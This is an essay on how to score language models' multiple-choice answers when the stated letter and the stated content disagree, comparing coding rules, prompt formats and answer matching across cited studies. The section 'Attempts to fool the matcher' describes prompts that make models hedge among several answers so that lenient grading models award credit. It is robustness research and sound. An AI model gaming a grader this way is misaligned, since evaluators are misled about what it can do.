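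Here the model deliberately chooses an option that fits its own answer poorly, and gives the correct letter for that option. The scorer can look for words such as "closest" or "best matches", or for a stated result that no option contains. Coding by content gives N because the model's own answer matches no option, while coding by letter records the option it chose. If that option is the key, coding by letter gives the model a point for an answer it never reached.

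The pendulum item from Tufino and colleagues is the clearest recent example. The bob moves in a circle even in free fall, because a rigid rod keeps pulling it towards the pivot. GPT-5.2 gave circular motion in 18 of 30 runs. In the other 12, it stated that this pull "cannot be sustained", so it concluded that the path was a straight line, but then answered "parabolic motion" instead.

### The relativity study

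That item comes from the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, a 21-item test written for physics students at the University of Trento. The test was not available online when Tufino and colleagues gave it to three models in December 2025 and January 2026, so the models could not have memorised it. Each model had to describe the picture and work through the physics before stating a letter.

The researchers coded all 1,890 responses, including the correct ones, on three yes-or-no criteria. Vision is whether the model describes the picture correctly. Physics is whether it applies the relevant principles correctly, even if it has misread the picture. Coordination is whether the letter follows from what the model has just written, even if that is wrong. The drone answers failed only on vision. The 12 pendulum answers passed on vision but failed on physics and coordination.

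Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 88.6% and GPT-5.2 73.3%. Nearly all of Flash's and Pro's errors came from misread pictures. All 17 coordination failures, 0.9% of all responses, came from GPT-5.2. Twelve were on the pendulum, two on item 10, one on item 6 and two on item 2. In the two on item 2, the letter was right. The model misread a diagram, described it correctly at the end of its reasoning, and answered in line with the second description. A scorer who goes by the model's final stated content would not count these two as mismatches.

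GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, because OpenAI's software doesn't let users set the randomness of the output with reasoning on. The researchers later repeated its runs with reasoning at medium and high. Average accuracy rose to 85% and 86%, and accuracy on the pendulum item went from 60% to 100% at both levels. Reasoning seems to have corrected the model's physics on that item, which doesn't show that it prevents mismatches in general. Once the model worked out that the bob moves in a circle, one of the options matched its answer, and it no longer had to settle for the closest one. Items 6 and 10 showed no clear improvement. Item 6 went from 87% to 80% at medium and 90% at high, and item 10 went from 77% to 80% at medium and 70% at high. The researchers give only accuracy for these later runs, so it is unclear whether the coordination failures on those items disappeared.

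### Images, models and reasoning

Across the studies, the mismatch rate runs from under 1% to more than a quarter of responses. Pictures clearly contribute, but a screenshot alone doesn't produce a high rate. Both physics tests used screenshots, and one gave 26.8% and 10.8% while the other gave 2.7% at most. The more likely cause is the options themselves, since the older test has lettered arrows, whereas the options that Tufino and colleagues quote are in words. But the later study also used newer models and a separate field for the letter, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one of these differences. Typed text doesn't guarantee agreement either, since Llama had a mismatch rate of 9%.

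The evidence that the model affects how often mismatches occur is clearer. ChatGPT-4 and ChatGPT-4o received identical screenshots, and the same researchers coded both sets of answers the same way. ChatGPT-4o, the newer model, had well under half as many mismatches.

There is little evidence on whether reasoning affects mismatches between letter and content. Both Gemini models had reasoning on and GPT-5.2 had it off, so the difference between them could come from either the model or the setting. Ku switched reasoning off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and their accuracy on the 1,037 law school questions fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points, but those figures don't show how many of the lost answers were mismatches. Mismatches are also harder to detect in reasoning models because part of the reasoning can be hidden. OpenAI, for example, returns only a summary of GPT-5's reasoning. If the hidden part supports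 one option and the visible answer names another, the scorer sees a consistent response. This could explain some of the apparent improvement in newer models.

A scorer can usually recognise a forced choice or a conclusion that contradicts the argument by reading the response. The other three causes can all produce the same sentence, the right content with the wrong letter, and telling them apart takes new runs with altered items:

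| Change to the item | Misread layout | Weak binding | Letter preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the options out as text | Mismatches mostly stop | They continue | They continue |
| Keep the options in place and swap their letters | The wrong letter is still a neighbour's | Wrong letters stay scattered | The same letter keeps coming up |

These are predictions from the mechanisms, not published results, and they would be less distinct in a model with two of the faults at once. Polverini and colleagues ran neither check on their ChatGPT answers, and they say they cannot exclude a bias towards certain options.

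## Choosing which rule to use

A model that answers "A. Paris" when Paris is option C has correctly named the capital of France but given the wrong letter. Whether it should get the point depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Nobody can measure mathematical reasoning directly, as they can height. Social scientists call an ability like this a *construct*, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are evidence about the construct. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only about half offered any evidence of construct validity.

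Whether coding by letter is valid depends on how the scores are interpreted and used. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adopts the view from educational testing that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of the scores, not to the test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) turns this view into a procedure of first stating the inference and then listing the conditions under which it holds.

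ChatGPT-4o's content score on the physics test was 67.0%. The model would get that mark in an exam only if the examiner accepted descriptions in place of letters, which a marking machine doesn't. To conclude that it can work out the answers to about two-thirds of such problems, we have to assume that choosing an option is not part of the problem, which is true of many items on the test but not all.

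Many people who score answers never choose a rule, because their software already has one. The program in *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a paper on questions about audio, looks for an option's text in the final answer and turns to the letter only if it finds none. The program in *Don't Blink* (2026), on questions about images, looks for a letter first. If Paris is option C and the chatbot answers "A. Paris", the first program returns C and the second returns A. Precedent is a poor reason to choose either rule. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) requires researchers to justify each metric by more than its use in prior work.

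### Coding by letter

Scoring by letter holds a chatbot to the same standard as a student, who gets no point for working out the right answer but marking the wrong box. Choosing an option is also part of answering a multiple-choice question. Test authors write wrong options to tempt people who half understand the subject, so a model that can't tell the right option from the others has not finished the task.

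Scoring by stated letter also leaves coders little to decide. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models on a translated version of MMLU in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, and scored the answers with a program that extracts the option letter. On a sample of 310 responses, the program and a human reviewer agreed 98.1% of the time on whether the chosen option was right.

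But a letter score can end up measuring how well a model matches its answer to a letter, rather than how well it knows the subject. ChatGPT-4 scored zero by letter on item 20 of the physics test, although it described the right answer in every run. Two coders could agree on all 60 letters and both wrongly report that the model got the physics wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) argues more generally that even if a fixed grading rule always gives the same verdict, somebody still has to show that it measures the ability in question.

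Format failures can account for most of the variance in a score. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) tested models on MMLU questions using several versions of the prompt. Across four versions, the wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. Messing excluded that version because its answer format differed from the others'. Counting its cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance to 70%.

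Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to test a model's skill with the answer format separately. For items with lettered arrows, an evaluator could show the model only the answer options and ask which letter belongs to the arrow pointing left. If the model often gets that wrong, its letter score on those items is weak evidence of how well it knows physics.

The argument that chatbots and students should be scored the same way is also weaker than it looks. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), applying the same procedure to two things is neither necessary nor sufficient for measuring both validly. Polverini and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o often couldn't determine whether one marked point was to the left or right of another, an error they consider uncharacteristic of students. Reading a list of lettered arrows is probably trivial for a physics student but hard for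 such a model, so the same answer sheet may test different abilities in each.

### Coding by content

Polverini and colleagues prefer coding by content for judging how well the models handle physics diagrams. They argue that it tracks that ability more directly because it leaves out the step of selecting an option. Coding by content can lower scores as well as raise them, since it gives no credit for a correct letter that a model reached by mistake, as on item 4.

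Scoring by content becomes lenient when the coder is generous, because the coder has to decide whether a description fits an option, and descriptions are often vague. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) uses a language model to match free-text answers to options, and instructs it to "choose the closest option" if the answer is imperfect or incomplete. Polverini and colleagues were stricter and coded "down and to the left" as not answered. A matcher with the 2026 paper's instructions would have had to pick an option, and might have picked the correct one.

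Yeom and colleagues measured this kind of generosity in a language model they originally used to read each whole response and judge whether it was factually correct. On the multiple-choice questions, the model marked 66.0% of the sampled responses correct, while human reviewers accepted 37.9%. It approved 55 responses whose selected option the reviewer had marked wrong. The model was not strictly coding by content, because it saw the reference answer and never had to name an option. But a content coder who can see the answer key faces much the same temptation to be generous, and can resist it by matching the description to the options before looking at the key.

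Another objection to scoring by content is that it can hide a real failure to read the options, and stricter coding doesn't address this. In item 20 the options are arrows with letters beside them, and matching an arrow to its letter isn't a physics skill. But in item 31 the options are graphs, and ChatGPT-4o couldn't find the one that matched its own correct description. Physics courses teach students to recognise a graph from a description, so a model that can't do this lacks part of the skill the item tests.

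Coding by content gives full credit in both cases. For item 31, that credit is hard to defend if the score is supposed to show that the model can interpret graphs. Scoring this one item by letter and the rest by content would lower ChatGPT-4o's score from 67.0% to 63.9%. An evaluator can reasonably use a mixed rule like this, as long as someone sorts the items by what their options require before any answers come in.

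### The agreement rule

The Paris example makes coding by content look more natural than it is, because almost everybody already knows the capital of France. Suppose a model has to say in which of four years a treaty was signed, and it answers "B. 1648" when 1648 is option D. A reader who doesn't know the date can't tell whether to trust the letter or the year. The scorer can tell only by checking the answer key, which the reader doesn't have. On this argument, the model has given no usable answer and should not earn the point. Molfese and colleagues' annotators treated such responses this way.

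Requiring the letter and the content to agree lowers the score. On the physics test, ChatGPT-4 would fall below even its letter score. Someone who sees only the agreement score might conclude that the model is bad at physics, when much of the loss comes from misread letters.

The rule also gives two different errors the same code. If the correct option is "C. Paris", a response of "A. Paris" has the right answer with the wrong letter, while "C. Berlin" has the wrong answer and happens to match the right letter. The rule codes both as N, along with refusals and responses that stop halfway, though a developer would fix these problems in different ways. It would be easy to add a separate code for conflicts between letter and content and still award them no point.

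The agreement rule also favors models that give only a letter, because a letter alone can't conflict with the content. Suppose two models are equally capable and mix up letters equally often, but only one states the content along with the letter. If C is correct and Berlin is a different option, that model loses the point for writing "C. Berlin", while the other keeps it for writing "C". An evaluator who uses the rule to compare models should therefore require all of them to state both the letter and the content.

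### Matching the rule to the purpose

| Purpose | Main rule | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing a model with students | Letter | Content |
| Estimating subject knowledge | Content | Letter |
| Judging a tutor whose explanations people read | Agreement | Content, and a rating of the explanations |
| Judging a system that passes its letter to another program | Letter, extracted the way the system does it | Share of mismatches |

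The students' physics tests were marked by letter. Comparing those marks with a model's content score gives the model credit for slips that lose students points, and it reverses the result for ChatGPT-4. A fair comparison by content would also need the students' explanations, which Polverini and colleagues didn't have. The letter score supports a modest claim about whether the model would do better or worse than these students on the same test. It doesn't show which of them understands more physics, because the answer sheet may be harder for the model to use.

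**Subject knowledge.** In a test of subject knowledge, the letter is only a way to report the answer, and mistakes with it obscure what the model knows. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) ask whether a strong maths score shows broad reasoning ability or just skill at taking maths tests. Scoring by content removes the need for one part of that test-taking skill, matching an answer to its letter, but a model that has seen the options can still work by elimination or adjust its result to fit one of them.

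If an evaluator only wants to measure knowledge, it may be better to drop the options. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that multiple choice tests knowledge incompletely and recommend formats in which models construct and explain their answers. Open questions can also help check the coding. Two measures of the same thing should broadly agree, so an evaluator can ask the model a sample of the questions without options and see, item by item, whether the letter codes or the content codes match those results better. This works for a question about a direction or a number, but not for one that can't be answered without its options, such as "Which of these graphs is correct?"

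For a tutor, the agreement rule fits best, at least when people use the tutor for lettered exercises. A learner reads both the letter and the explanation, and if they conflict, the learner has to work out which one is wrong, though they are usually the person least able to do so. If learners ask open questions and never see a letter, only the content matters.

Even a high agreement score is weak evidence that the explanation is sound. In the sample from Yeom and colleagues, scoring by option matched the reviewers' verdict on the option almost perfectly but their verdict on the whole response only 85.6% of the time, mainly because some right options came with wrong justifications. Polverini and colleagues describe how this could affect a physics student. ChatGPT-4o often invoked the right-hand rule, a way of finding directions with the fingers and thumb. On items about the force on a moving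 charge or a current, it stated the rule correctly in 95% of the responses that mentioned it, but misapplied it in 70% of those. It also stated different versions of the rule when it answered the same question again. Somebody has to read and rate such explanations separately from the chosen options.

The evaluator should also test the tutor where people use it. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven chatbot systems through their websites and through their APIs, the connections that programmers use. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the APIs. That is about half the change in ChatGPT-4o's score when scoring switches from letter to content, so an evaluator who picks the right rule but tests the wrong version of the product can still get a substantially wrong score.

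Scoring by the stated letter is appropriate when another program will act on that letter. Suppose a company has a model sort customer complaints into categories A to D, and a second program forwards each complaint according to the letter. If the model writes "A. Billing" when billing is category C, the complaint goes to department A. The second program ignores the word "billing", so a content score would overstate how well the system works. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to reflect the conditions of actual use as far as practical. Here, the scorer should extract the letter exactly as the second program does. If that program takes the first capital letter in the response, the scorer should too, even where a human would read the response differently.

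Right letters chosen by mistake count here, because those complaints still reach the right place. But they are a poor basis for predicting next month's results, so the share of mismatches belongs beside the score. That share also shows whether adding a check would be worthwhile. If the company changes the second program to send every conflicting answer to a person, the agreement rule becomes the right one for the answers that go through automatically, and the number of conflicts measures how much work is left for people.

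### Fixing the rule before the scores are known

Someone who picks a rule after seeing the scores can always defend the choice, because each rule has a respectable argument for it. For ChatGPT-4, the choice changes the score by at least 11.8 points, which is the difference between the highest possible agreement score and the content score. The standard error of its score was 0.8 points. More runs would reduce the standard error but would not change the 11.8-point difference.

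Messing compares trying prompts and scoring methods until one gives a favourable score to p-hacking. In p-hacking, a researcher repeats a statistical analysis in different ways until it gives a publishable result. This can happen without bad faith, because a researcher who expected the new model to win, and finds that it loses when answers are scored by letter, will look harder for faults in the letter codes than one who got the expected result.

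Before scoring the full set of answers, the evaluator should therefore write down the purpose, the main rule and how to treat awkward cases, such as a bare letter or a description that fits two options. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) has a checklist for such plans that includes a definition of the construct and a rubric with explicit edge cases. A small pilot helps because few people can foresee every awkward case without looking at some responses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of automated descriptions of neurons, ran a pilot with 40 neurons, then ruled out any "rubric choice after the fact" in its plan before extending to 400.

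Plans sometimes need correcting. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, froze its decision and exclusion rules before the full data collection, amended them once before anyone had computed a main result, and lists every later deviation. Yeom and colleagues had to make a bigger change, dropping their language-model judge for the multiple-choice questions after human review showed how many wrong answers it accepted. Scoring by option instead widened the measured accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 3.8 points to 19.8.

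That change is acceptable because the reviewers had rated the sample without seeing the judge's verdicts, so the case for switching rested on the judge's errors rather than the size of the gap. Yeom and colleagues also disclose the change and keep the judge's labels as a secondary analysis. However, as they acknowledge, they settled the details of the letter extraction after the human ratings were in, so the 98.1% agreement may be slightly inflated.

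Fixing the rule in advance doesn't stop every abuse. On a test full of lettered arrows, anyone who has read the earlier studies can guess that coding by content will give the higher score and commit to it beforehand for that reason. Reporting the other score as well protects against this. Messing also recommends reporting, beside the main estimate, how much the result depends on design choices of this kind.

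Averaging the letter and content scores is no substitute for choosing between them, because they measure different things. Messing recommends averaging over different prompts and judges, but only if the prompts measure the same construct and the scoring method is held constant. ChatGPT-4's average of the two scores is about 55.5%, which is neither the mark it would get in an exam nor an estimate of how often it works out the right answer.

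Polverini and colleagues began by coding letters, as in their earlier work. They added coding by content only after noticing that letters and descriptions sometimes disagreed, and then used it for most of the later analysis. Because they published both scores for both models, readers can see which findings depend on the choice of rule.

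## Asking so that letter and content agree

Before running the model, evaluators can choose the prompt and option format as well as the scoring rule. The prompt and option format affect how often letter and content conflict, and whether anyone can detect the conflicts.

| Measure | Effect on mismatches | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bare letter | Hides them | Leaves no content to check |
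| Ask for letter and wording in separate fields | Exposes them | Some badly formatted answers |
| Type out options that were in a picture | Prevents those caused by the layout | The item may test less |
| Remove the letters and ask for the option's wording | Prevents them | Somebody has to match the wording to an option |
| Ask once for a code and once for the content | Exposes the code's effect on the score | Twice as many runs |
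| Drop the options | Prevents them | Many questions become unusable |

### Bare letters

Many evaluators allow only a letter. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), a test of what models know about early literacy, uses a prompt that ends "Stop exactly after the letter." This makes the answer easy to extract but leaves almost no content to compare with the letter. When *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* asked two Claude models for one letter only, at most 115 of the 8,128 replies in a run were longer than a single character. A model can still attach the wrong letter to the option it prefers, but a scorer would find almost no mismatches in these replies, whatever the true rate.

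A valid letter also doesn't show that the model understood what the letter stood for. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested models whose output is always valid because the software only lets them return one of a fixed set of named options, each with a written definition. The models still tended to follow an option's name when it conflicted with the definition, and a format check can't detect this.

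### Letter and wording in separate fields

The cheapest way to expose mismatches is to ask for both parts of the answer on separate lines:

```
Work through the question first. Then finish with two lines:
Option text: <the option you choose, copied exactly>
Option letter: <the letter in front of that option>
If no option matches your answer, write NONE on both lines.
```

The option's text should come before its letter. If the letter came first, a model that had picked the wrong letter could copy the text next to it, and the letter and text would agree on an option the model never argued for. Wong and colleagues' experiments also support this order, since the small models they studied seemed to choose the content before the letter.

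A program can look up the copied text in the option list, ignoring capitals and punctuation. If the text belongs to a different letter from the one on the second line, the response is a mismatch. If it matches no option, a person has to read the response. Picture options have no wording to copy, so the prompt has to ask for a short description on the first line instead, and a person will usually have to match that description to an option.

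The last line of the template is for models that would otherwise pick the closest option, as GPT-5.2 did with the falling pendulum. Students don't normally get that choice, so the line changes the task slightly, and an evaluator who wants to compare models with students should leave it out.

No published study seems to have compared a two-field prompt with an ordinary one on the same items. The template might prevent some mismatches, because copying the option makes the model process it again. It won't catch a response whose reasoning supports Europe but whose fields read "Africa" and "B", because the two fields agree.

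The evaluator still needs a rule for conflicts between letter and content, and existing tools handle them in three ways. *xFinder* (2024), which trains language models to extract answers, follows the agreement rule and records "[No valid answer]". *xVerify* (2025), a similar tool for checking answers, scores by content. *Understanding the Role of LLMs in Multimodal Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) uses a judge prompt that accepts an answer if either the letter or the wording is right. This last rule credits both "A. Paris" and "C. Berlin", so it hides mismatches even when they are plain in the response. On the physics test, it would have given ChatGPT-4 between 62% and 69%, more than the model scored by letter or by content.

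Extra fields also give the model more chances to break the format. *SATA-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of questions with several correct options, asked for the chosen labels in JSON, a structured data format. In 2.9% of cases the program found no match, and a second language model had to extract the answer. The same rate on GPQA Diamond would affect about six of the 198 questions, so scoring those responses as wrong could lower a model's score by up to three percentage points. Strict formats make extraction easier but can lower accuracy, which is a reason to let the model reason freely first and to keep the required lines short.

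### Typed options instead of pictures

If a model misreads the layout of a picture, typing the options out should prevent the resulting mismatches, but not those with other causes.

Whether typing the options is fair depends on what they show. Typing the lettered arrows of item 20 on the physics test doesn't remove any of the physics. But much of the skill tested by item 31 would be lost if its graphs were typed as text, because ChatGPT-4o might then only have to match its own description to one in a list.

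One alternative is to upload each graph as a separate image with its letter typed in front. The model would still have to recognise the right curve, but it could no longer confuse one graph's letter with the next one's. I expect this to be the better choice for graphs, but no study seems to have tested it or measured how much typed options reduce mismatches.

Typed options can also give away the answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and typed options from six video benchmarks without the videos. The model kept about half of its usual accuracy and, after a correction for chance, 29% of its advantage over guessing. Those benchmarks had typed options from the start, so the result doesn't show what happens when someone replaces pictures with words. It is still a reason to write descriptions of equal length and detail, and to run the new items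 once without the question's picture.

### The option's wording instead of its letter

An evaluator can also remove the letters. Nowak and colleagues put the same dash in front of every option and told the model to finish with "the answer is" followed by an exact copy of its chosen option. A program converts that final phrase and each option into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the option whose numbers are most similar to the phrase's. An answer that paraphrases the right option slightly can still be marked correct.

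The researchers compared this with ordinary lettered questions on 13 open models and five established benchmarks. They moved the correct answer to different positions and measured how much each model's accuracy varied. With dashes and full wording, the variance was on average a third as large as with letters. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, it hardly changed on average. Nowak and colleagues point out that their method does not remove any preference a model has for a position.

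The method takes little extra computing time, about 3% in the paper's test. Its effect on accuracy varies. With the options in their original order, the 13 models averaged 55.4% on MMLU-Pro with letters and 52.9% with dashes, calculated from the paper's results. Nemotron 3 Nano's score fell by 8.3 points. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the average rose by half a point.

Nowak and colleagues tested the two changes separately on their questions made of random words, and asking for the wording reduced the bias more than replacing the letters did. An evaluator who can't alter the option list can therefore get much of the benefit from the instruction alone.

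If the response contains no letter, letter and content can't conflict. But the matching program always picks the most similar option, even if the model's answer fits none of them. The evaluator can set a minimum similarity and have a person read every answer that falls below it.

The matching method can matter as much as the prompt. *A, B, C, or Stable?* had models answer in words with the options in view, then matched their answers to the options in two ways. For Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU, accuracy was 15.1 points lower than with ordinary letter answers when a program matched by wording and similarity, but only 1.1 points lower when a language model did the matching. Many of the lost points came from answers the program couldn't score. For GPT-4.1 mini, accuracy was slightly higher with both matching methods than with letter answers.

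### The same question answered by code and by content

*Correct Choices, Failed Sequences* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) introduces Choice2Seq, a benchmark that mainly tests whether models can build an answer one character at a time. It also compares giving an answer as a code with giving the same answer in full. The benchmark has 384 multiplication problems and 384 dictionary definitions for which the model has to find the noun. Each item has eight possible answers of equal length.

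| Model | Task | Answer as a code | Answer written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Multiplication | 25.3% | 98.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Definitions | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiplication | 15.4% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Definitions | 94.5% | 96.9% |

The 73-point difference in the first row may have arisen because Qwen3.5-27B had to produce the code in one step, with its reasoning mode off, whereas writing out a product of up to eight digits gave it several steps in which to calculate. A label-binding failure is less likely, because the model had no trouble attaching codes to nouns in the second row. The researchers also read the two kinds of answer differently, choosing among the permitted codes in one case and letting the model generate text in the other. The result is mainly a reason to avoid bare codes for problems that need working out.

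A smaller test in the same paper comes closer to isolating the code. Qwen3.5-27B received a string of characters and had to say which one stood at a given position. With digit strings, it got 41 of 48 right when each option's name was the character itself, and 14 when the names were meaningless. When the prompt also listed every character with its position, the model was right with both kinds of name. It seems to have handled the codes when the content was easy to find, but not when it had to work out both at once.

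Asking for content can also fail. In another test, Lai and colleagues asked for the character itself, but Qwen3.5-27B often returned the code of the right option. In one case the answer was 9 and the model gave the letter assigned to 9, which strict scoring counted as wrong. Across three prompt wordings and three option orders, all the statistically significant differences for this model favoured codes. For Qwen3-8B, some favoured codes and others favoured content.

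An evaluator can run the same comparison on a sample of items before the main test. A large difference shows that the answer format affects the score. It doesn't show that the letter and content disagree in any particular response, because the two answers come from separate runs and the model may choose a different option in each.

### Free answers matched to the key

The most drastic measure is to drop the options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) recommend this in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. In answer matching, the model under test is given only the question, and it answers in its own words. A second language model then receives the question, that answer and the content of the key, and decides whether the answer and the key mean the same thing. This is much easier than judging without a key, because the second model doesn't have to determine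 whether the answer is true.

The researchers first checked the method on difficult maths problems, where a program can reliably verify the answer. They used Scott's π to measure agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. The far larger DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.98 with the answer key and 0.72 without it. Ordinary multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because the model picked the right option for problems it couldn't solve without options.

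For questions with answers in words, people graded 800 responses by four models to questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. They used web searches and calculators, and spent over a minute on each response on average. The analysis kept the 493 MMLU-Pro and 126 GPQA Diamond questions that both graders considered specific enough to have one answer without the options. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did, and the small Qwen3-4B came close. The questions were often outside the graders' expertise, so they had to rely on the answer key too. The check therefore shows that the matchers compare answers as people do, but a wrong key would lead both to grade incorrectly.

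Answer matching prevents letter mismatches completely, and it needn't cost more. Chandak and colleagues found that models write longer responses when they see options, partly because they try again if their result isn't on the list. The bigger problem is that many questions depend on their options. Filtering these out removed more than half of the data and left a higher share of science and maths questions. In the MMLU sample used by *A, B, C, or Stable?*, 78 of the 1,140 questions had an option such as "all of the above", which means nothing without the other options.

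The remaining questions also become harder. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell by over 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Such scores are not comparable with published multiple-choice scores or with the marks of students who saw the options.

The choice of matcher can also affect measured accuracy, though Chandak and colleagues found that model rankings stayed very stable across three matchers. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, two language models graded the same free answers about videos against the key, and the resulting accuracies differed by up to 11.9 points, more than the difference between coding ChatGPT-4 by letter and by content. Those graders gave marks out of 100, with 80 as the pass mark, so part of the disagreement may come from how strictly each marked.

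That study also tried a compromise for systems that search a video in several steps, showing them the options only when they have to give a final answer. Scores were within 3.4 points of those from ordinary multiple choice in all 18 comparisons. The options can't guide the search this way, but the system still has to pick one at the end, so its letter and content can disagree.

### Attempts to fool the matcher

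A free answer can name two possibilities, and a lenient matcher might accept it because one of them is right. Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, tested this on GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen2.5 7B, with four models as matchers. They used three prompts. In one, they asked for 10 to 15 sentences instead of three or four. In another, they encouraged the model to include several answers when it was unsure. In the last, they asked it to put the most correct option near the start and the most incorrect one near the end, and to present both as valid.

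Scores mostly fell when models hedged on GPQA Diamond. Matchers that had to answer yes or no changed a verdict from wrong to right on at most 9.4% of questions. Matchers that could give partial credit raised the score on 13% to 49% of questions, counting even small rises. Yes-or-no matching is therefore safer.

These results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. The hedging prompt told the model that it did "not need to provide an accurate answer", so some of the drop may reflect worse answers. Khatore and colleagues used fixed prompts and didn't search for wording that would fool a particular matcher. One small matcher, Gemma 2 2B, gave far higher scores than the others on GPQA Diamond, in some cases marking every answer in a group correct. An evaluator using a small matcher should first compare its grades with a person's on a sample that includes hedged answers.

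## Coding answers by hand

A person's codes are a fair standard for a matching program only if a second person with the same instructions would assign nearly the same ones. Most responses are easy to code consistently. In *Evaluating vision-capable chatbots in interpreting kinematics graphs*, both researchers independently coded all 6,240 responses by letter. Most responses took less than a minute each, and the researchers agreed on 97.4% to 99.6% of responses, depending on the chatbot. Written instructions matter for responses that are hard to code and for coding by content.

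### The procedure

The coder needs the question, its options, the response and a spreadsheet with one row per response.

1. Hide the key and, if possible, the name of the model.
2. Go through all the responses and record the letter that each one gives as its final answer. Ignore the content next to it.
3. Go through them again and record the option that matches what the model says the answer is. Ignore the letter, and ignore the argument that led to the answer.
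4. If a response gives only a letter or only content, copy the code into the other column and mark it as copied.
5. Write N in a column that yields no single option, and note the reason in a few words.
6. Have the spreadsheet fill in the agreement code, which is the shared code if the two columns match and N if they differ.
7. Uncover the key and compare it with each column.

The two passes keep the letter from influencing the content code. A coder who has just written "A" will tend to read a vague description as option A. Kung, Cheatham and colleagues (2023) took a similar precaution in *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, which tested ChatGPT on US medical licensing questions. Their physicians judged the accuracy of every answer before going back to judge whether each explanation supported its answer.

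Without step 4, an answer of just "C" would have a letter code but no content code, so it would count as a mismatch even though nothing in it conflicts. The mark makes it possible to check later what the results would have been under a stricter rule.

Some studies let annotators see the answer key, despite the risk that they will read answers too generously. The three annotators in *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean benchmark of questions with images, could see the correct answer while they judged whether a program had extracted the model's answer. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* used a safer order to check the keys of a video benchmark. Each annotator saw the existing key only after writing an answer and citing the relevant part of the video.

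### Hard cases

Suppose an item asks which of these countries borders France:

- A) Spain
- B) Italy
- C) Both of these
- D) Portugal

The table codes some invented responses to it.

| Case | Response | By letter | By content | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content, no letter | "The answer is Spain." | A (copied) | A | A |
| Letter, no content | "C" | C | C (copied) | C |
| Two letters | "It could be A or D." | N | N | N |
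| Answer revised midway | "A. Spain. But Italy does too, so the answer is C." | C | C | C |
| Content fits no option | "D. Germany" | D | N | N |
| Content fits two options | "A. The one on the Iberian Peninsula" | A | N | N |
| "Both", by two letters | "A and B, Spain and Italy" | N | C | N |
| "Both", by one country | "C. Spain" | C | A | N |
| Refusal | "I can't help with exam questions." | N | N | N |

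The code for the Iberian answer is the most debatable in the table. Spain and Portugal both fit the description, and the letter A can't decide between them because coding by content exists for cases in which the letter may be wrong. Oddly, this means that a bare "A" gets the code A under all three rules, while an "A" with a vague description gets N under two of them. An evaluator who finds that unacceptable can accept the letter whenever the description is compatible with it, as long as the written instructions include this exception.

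Options such as "both of these" are hard to code because choosing two other options can mean the same thing. The response "A and B, Spain and Italy" matches the content of option C, so its content code is C. Its letter code is N because the response doesn't state C, and a student who marked both A and B on an answer sheet would get no point either. The content code for "C. Spain" is A because the response names only Spain, and it would be generous to count that as "both".

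Some tests label parts of the question as well as the options. In the kinematics test used in the chatbot studies, some questions show several graphs labelled with Roman numerals and have options such as "B) I and III". If a chatbot writes only "I and III", its answer matches the content of a single option. The coder shouldn't treat the numeral I as an option letter.

A revised answer is easy to code if the response includes an explicit correction. Otherwise the coder has to look for the answer marked as final. The extraction prompt in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* uses the same test when several options appear, taking the one "most clearly marked as the final choice". A response that opens with "B" and ends with "the answer is C" counts as C. The coder should write N if a response opens with "B", ends by describing C and marks neither as final.

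A response can lack an answer without being a refusal. In April 2024, ChatGPT-4 worked through one graph question but ended with an offer to describe which graph matched. Such a response is coded N under every rule, however promising its reasoning. But "I don't know" is a valid choice on tests that offer it as an option, as some medical tests do.

Models also answer with labels that the question didn't offer. When *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* replaced the option letters with numbers, Gemini 3.6 Flash still answered 376 of 454 questions from one benchmark with a letter. The scoring program matched letters to options by position, so C counted as option 3. A human coder can do the same, since a lone C can hardly mean anything else.

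### How published studies settled these cases

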